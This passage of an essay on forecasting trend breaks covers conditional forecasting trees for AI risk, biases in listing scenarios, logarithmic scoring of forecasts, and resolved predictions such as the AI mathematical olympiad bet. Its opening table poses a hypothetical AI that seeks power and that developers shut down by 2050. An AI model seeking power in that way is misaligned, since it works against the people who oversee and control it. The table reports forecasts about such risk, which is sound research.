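| Event | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
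| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI investment with poor prospects for safety, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI that experts consider safe, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The revenue question is about whether a trend will continue, so a tree can include both trends and forks. The Turing test question was already popular on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On average, the superforecasters found the new questions for 2030 about nine times as informative as popular questions like that one.

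The rankings are fragile. The superforecasters' top two places each depended mostly on one person, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The experts' second-ranked question for 2030 was one that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of their first ranking. "Informative" also refers only to how much the participants expected to learn, which may differ from how much the event would reveal.

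The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%. A related study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also found that sceptics and worried experts mostly looked for different signs. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or harmful AI in practice, while the worried group cared more about research on making AI safe. The blog post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that such groups can be hard to compare because people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so one person's branches may not fit another's way of thinking.

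### Too many branches or too few

In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the chance of every combination of four warning signs, and the risk of extinction under each combination. Two of them had raised their overall estimates of that risk since the previous summer, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the increases.

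One of their co-authors, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had studied the second possibility years earlier. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked specialists in world politics how history might have gone differently. Those who believed strongly in general laws tended to deny that events they could already explain had nearly turned out otherwise. But when specialists imagined alternatives in detail, they judged those alternatives more likely, until their probabilities added up to more than one.

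A forecaster could easily make this mistake in the running example. Suppose they give the old trend an 80% chance and a fork 20%. They then think hard about five different forks and give each one 8%, so the total is now 120%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves the forks with 33%, and the mean forecast rises from 230-fold growth to 363-fold, though the forecaster has learned nothing. McCaslin and colleagues made the superforecasters' sixteen combinations add up to 100%, which prevents impossible totals but doesn't stop forecasters from shifting probability from dull branches to vivid ones.

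Base rates offer some protection against overestimating forks that feel plausible. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a blog post, accepts that imagined histories have serious pitfalls but defends some of them on the grounds that the necessary triggers are rare. For example, it argues that if Lenin had died in early 1917, nobody else was likely to have attempted a similar coup. Similarly, if each of the five forks needs a trigger that has occurred in only 2% of comparable decades, their combined probability can't exceed 10%.

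People also give too little probability to possibilities they haven't listed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Some participants saw a version that left out several important branches, such as faults in the ignition. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full diagram, these participants should have put about 47% of the failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Similarly, a forecaster whose named forks add up to 20% may have listed only half of the ways a trend could break.

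### Forks that nobody can describe

Future paradigm shifts seem impossible to list, because anyone who could describe the next paradigm would already have most of it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave much the same reason in 1957 when he argued that nobody can scientifically predict the growth of scientific knowledge.

The importance of a new approach may not be obvious even after somebody proposes it. *Paradigm shifts in forecasting*, a blog post, applies Kuhn's ideas to forecasting methods. Complicated methods often start out worse than simple ones and overtake them only when more data or computing power becomes available. Weather forecasters once did best by assuming that tomorrow would be like today or like the seasonal average, but computer simulations eventually became more reliable. The author admits he or she has no satisfactory way to tell beforehand which unimpressive new method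 will succeed.

Forecasters who model forks reply that they don't need to know what the next paradigm will be, just as an insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down. In the running example, the forecast depends only on the fork's 20% chance and the faster growth that follows, whatever the cause. Davidson's estimate likewise doesn't describe how anyone would build AGI.

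A method from code-breaking can even estimate how often to expect something unfamiliar. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind. If a field has had 20 forks, and eight of them resembled no other, there is about a 40% chance that the next fork will also be a new kind. (The result depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the forks into kinds.)

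The reply works better for the rate of forks than for their size. Suppose the running example also had a 1% chance of growth at three times the old pace. That branch would reach 32,768-fold growth in ten years and add more than 300 to the mean, more than the other two branches combined. A history of ordinary forks provides little evidence about such a branch. And if a new paradigm changes which quantity is worth measuring, the fork's size has no meaning in the old units.

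### Scoring a 20% forecast

A fork forecast can be tested only if the forecaster names a measure, a date and the size of the departure from trend that would count as a fork. For example, a forecaster might predict that the doubling time over the next three years will be less than half of what it was over the last five. Without those details, a supporter could call almost any good year a fork.

Researchers often score such forecasts with the logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

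q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. (McCaslin and colleagues' measure of uncertainty is this same expected score with the sign reversed.)

| Stated chance of a fork | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 2% | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 |

If one forecaster gives a fork a 2% chance, another gives it 20%, and no fork happens, the first forecaster's logarithmic score (using natural logs) is better by only 0.20. The first forecast gave that outcome a 98% chance and the second gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.2. If the fork happens, it is ten times as probable under the 20% forecast as under the 2% forecast. That is much stronger evidence, but it still can't show that 20% was right, since a forecast of 60% would have scored better.

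With many forks the small differences add up. This table shows roughly how many independent cases it takes before the evidence is expected to favour the correct forecaster by 20 to 1:

| Rival forecasts | If the higher one is right | If the lower one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 2% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% and 10% | 70 | 80 |
| 2% and 1% | 770 | 960 |

Testing whether forks have a 20% or a 2% chance per decade would be practical with a collection of technologies like Farmer and Lafond's. The last row is close to the rates that AI Impacts found for large jumps, and it would need hundreds of technologies, each with a decade of data. (Technologies that share a cause count as fewer cases.)

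Writing and judging that many questions may soon be easier than finding enough trends to ask about. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents search the web to write forecasting questions and later determine the answers. It produced 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. If each question had concerned a separate technology with a 2.2% yearly chance of a fork, there would have been about 33 forks in a year, compared with 16 at half that rate. That difference would be large enough to tell the two rates apart, but nobody has 1,500 well-measured, independent technology trends.

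Conditional trees also shorten the wait. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030, when their first questions resolve, whether participants change their minds as much as they had predicted. That would test whether participants' beliefs are consistent, but not whether a warning sign raises the risk of extinction. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public version of the series stays open until 2100. For questions that distant, *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes "reciprocal scoring", in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. This gives them a reason to make an effort now, but if they all overlook the same branch, none loses points for it.

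### Forecasts that have come due

To estimate the compute available by 2036, Davidson considered two possibilities for the cost of the most expensive training run, $100 million and $100 billion, and gave slightly more weight to the lower figure. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the lower figure was out of date 13 years before 2036. With Davidson's central settings, the lower figure gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 and the higher one gave 13%, so dropping the lower one raises his compute-based estimate. However, he used the two figures as rough bounds and not as a complete set of possibilities, so they can't be fairly scored as a forecast.

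Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth. In 2022 Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. He put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

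With forecasts of 8% from Christiano and 16% from Yudkowsky, the logarithmic rule puts Yudkowsky ahead by ln 2, or 0.69. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have led by only 0.09. The result doubles the credibility of Yudkowsky's forecast relative to Christiano's, which is useful but far from decisive. The medal also may not have involved a fork, because a gold medal is a fixed level of performance, and a steady trend steeper than Christiano expected would also have reached it by 2025.
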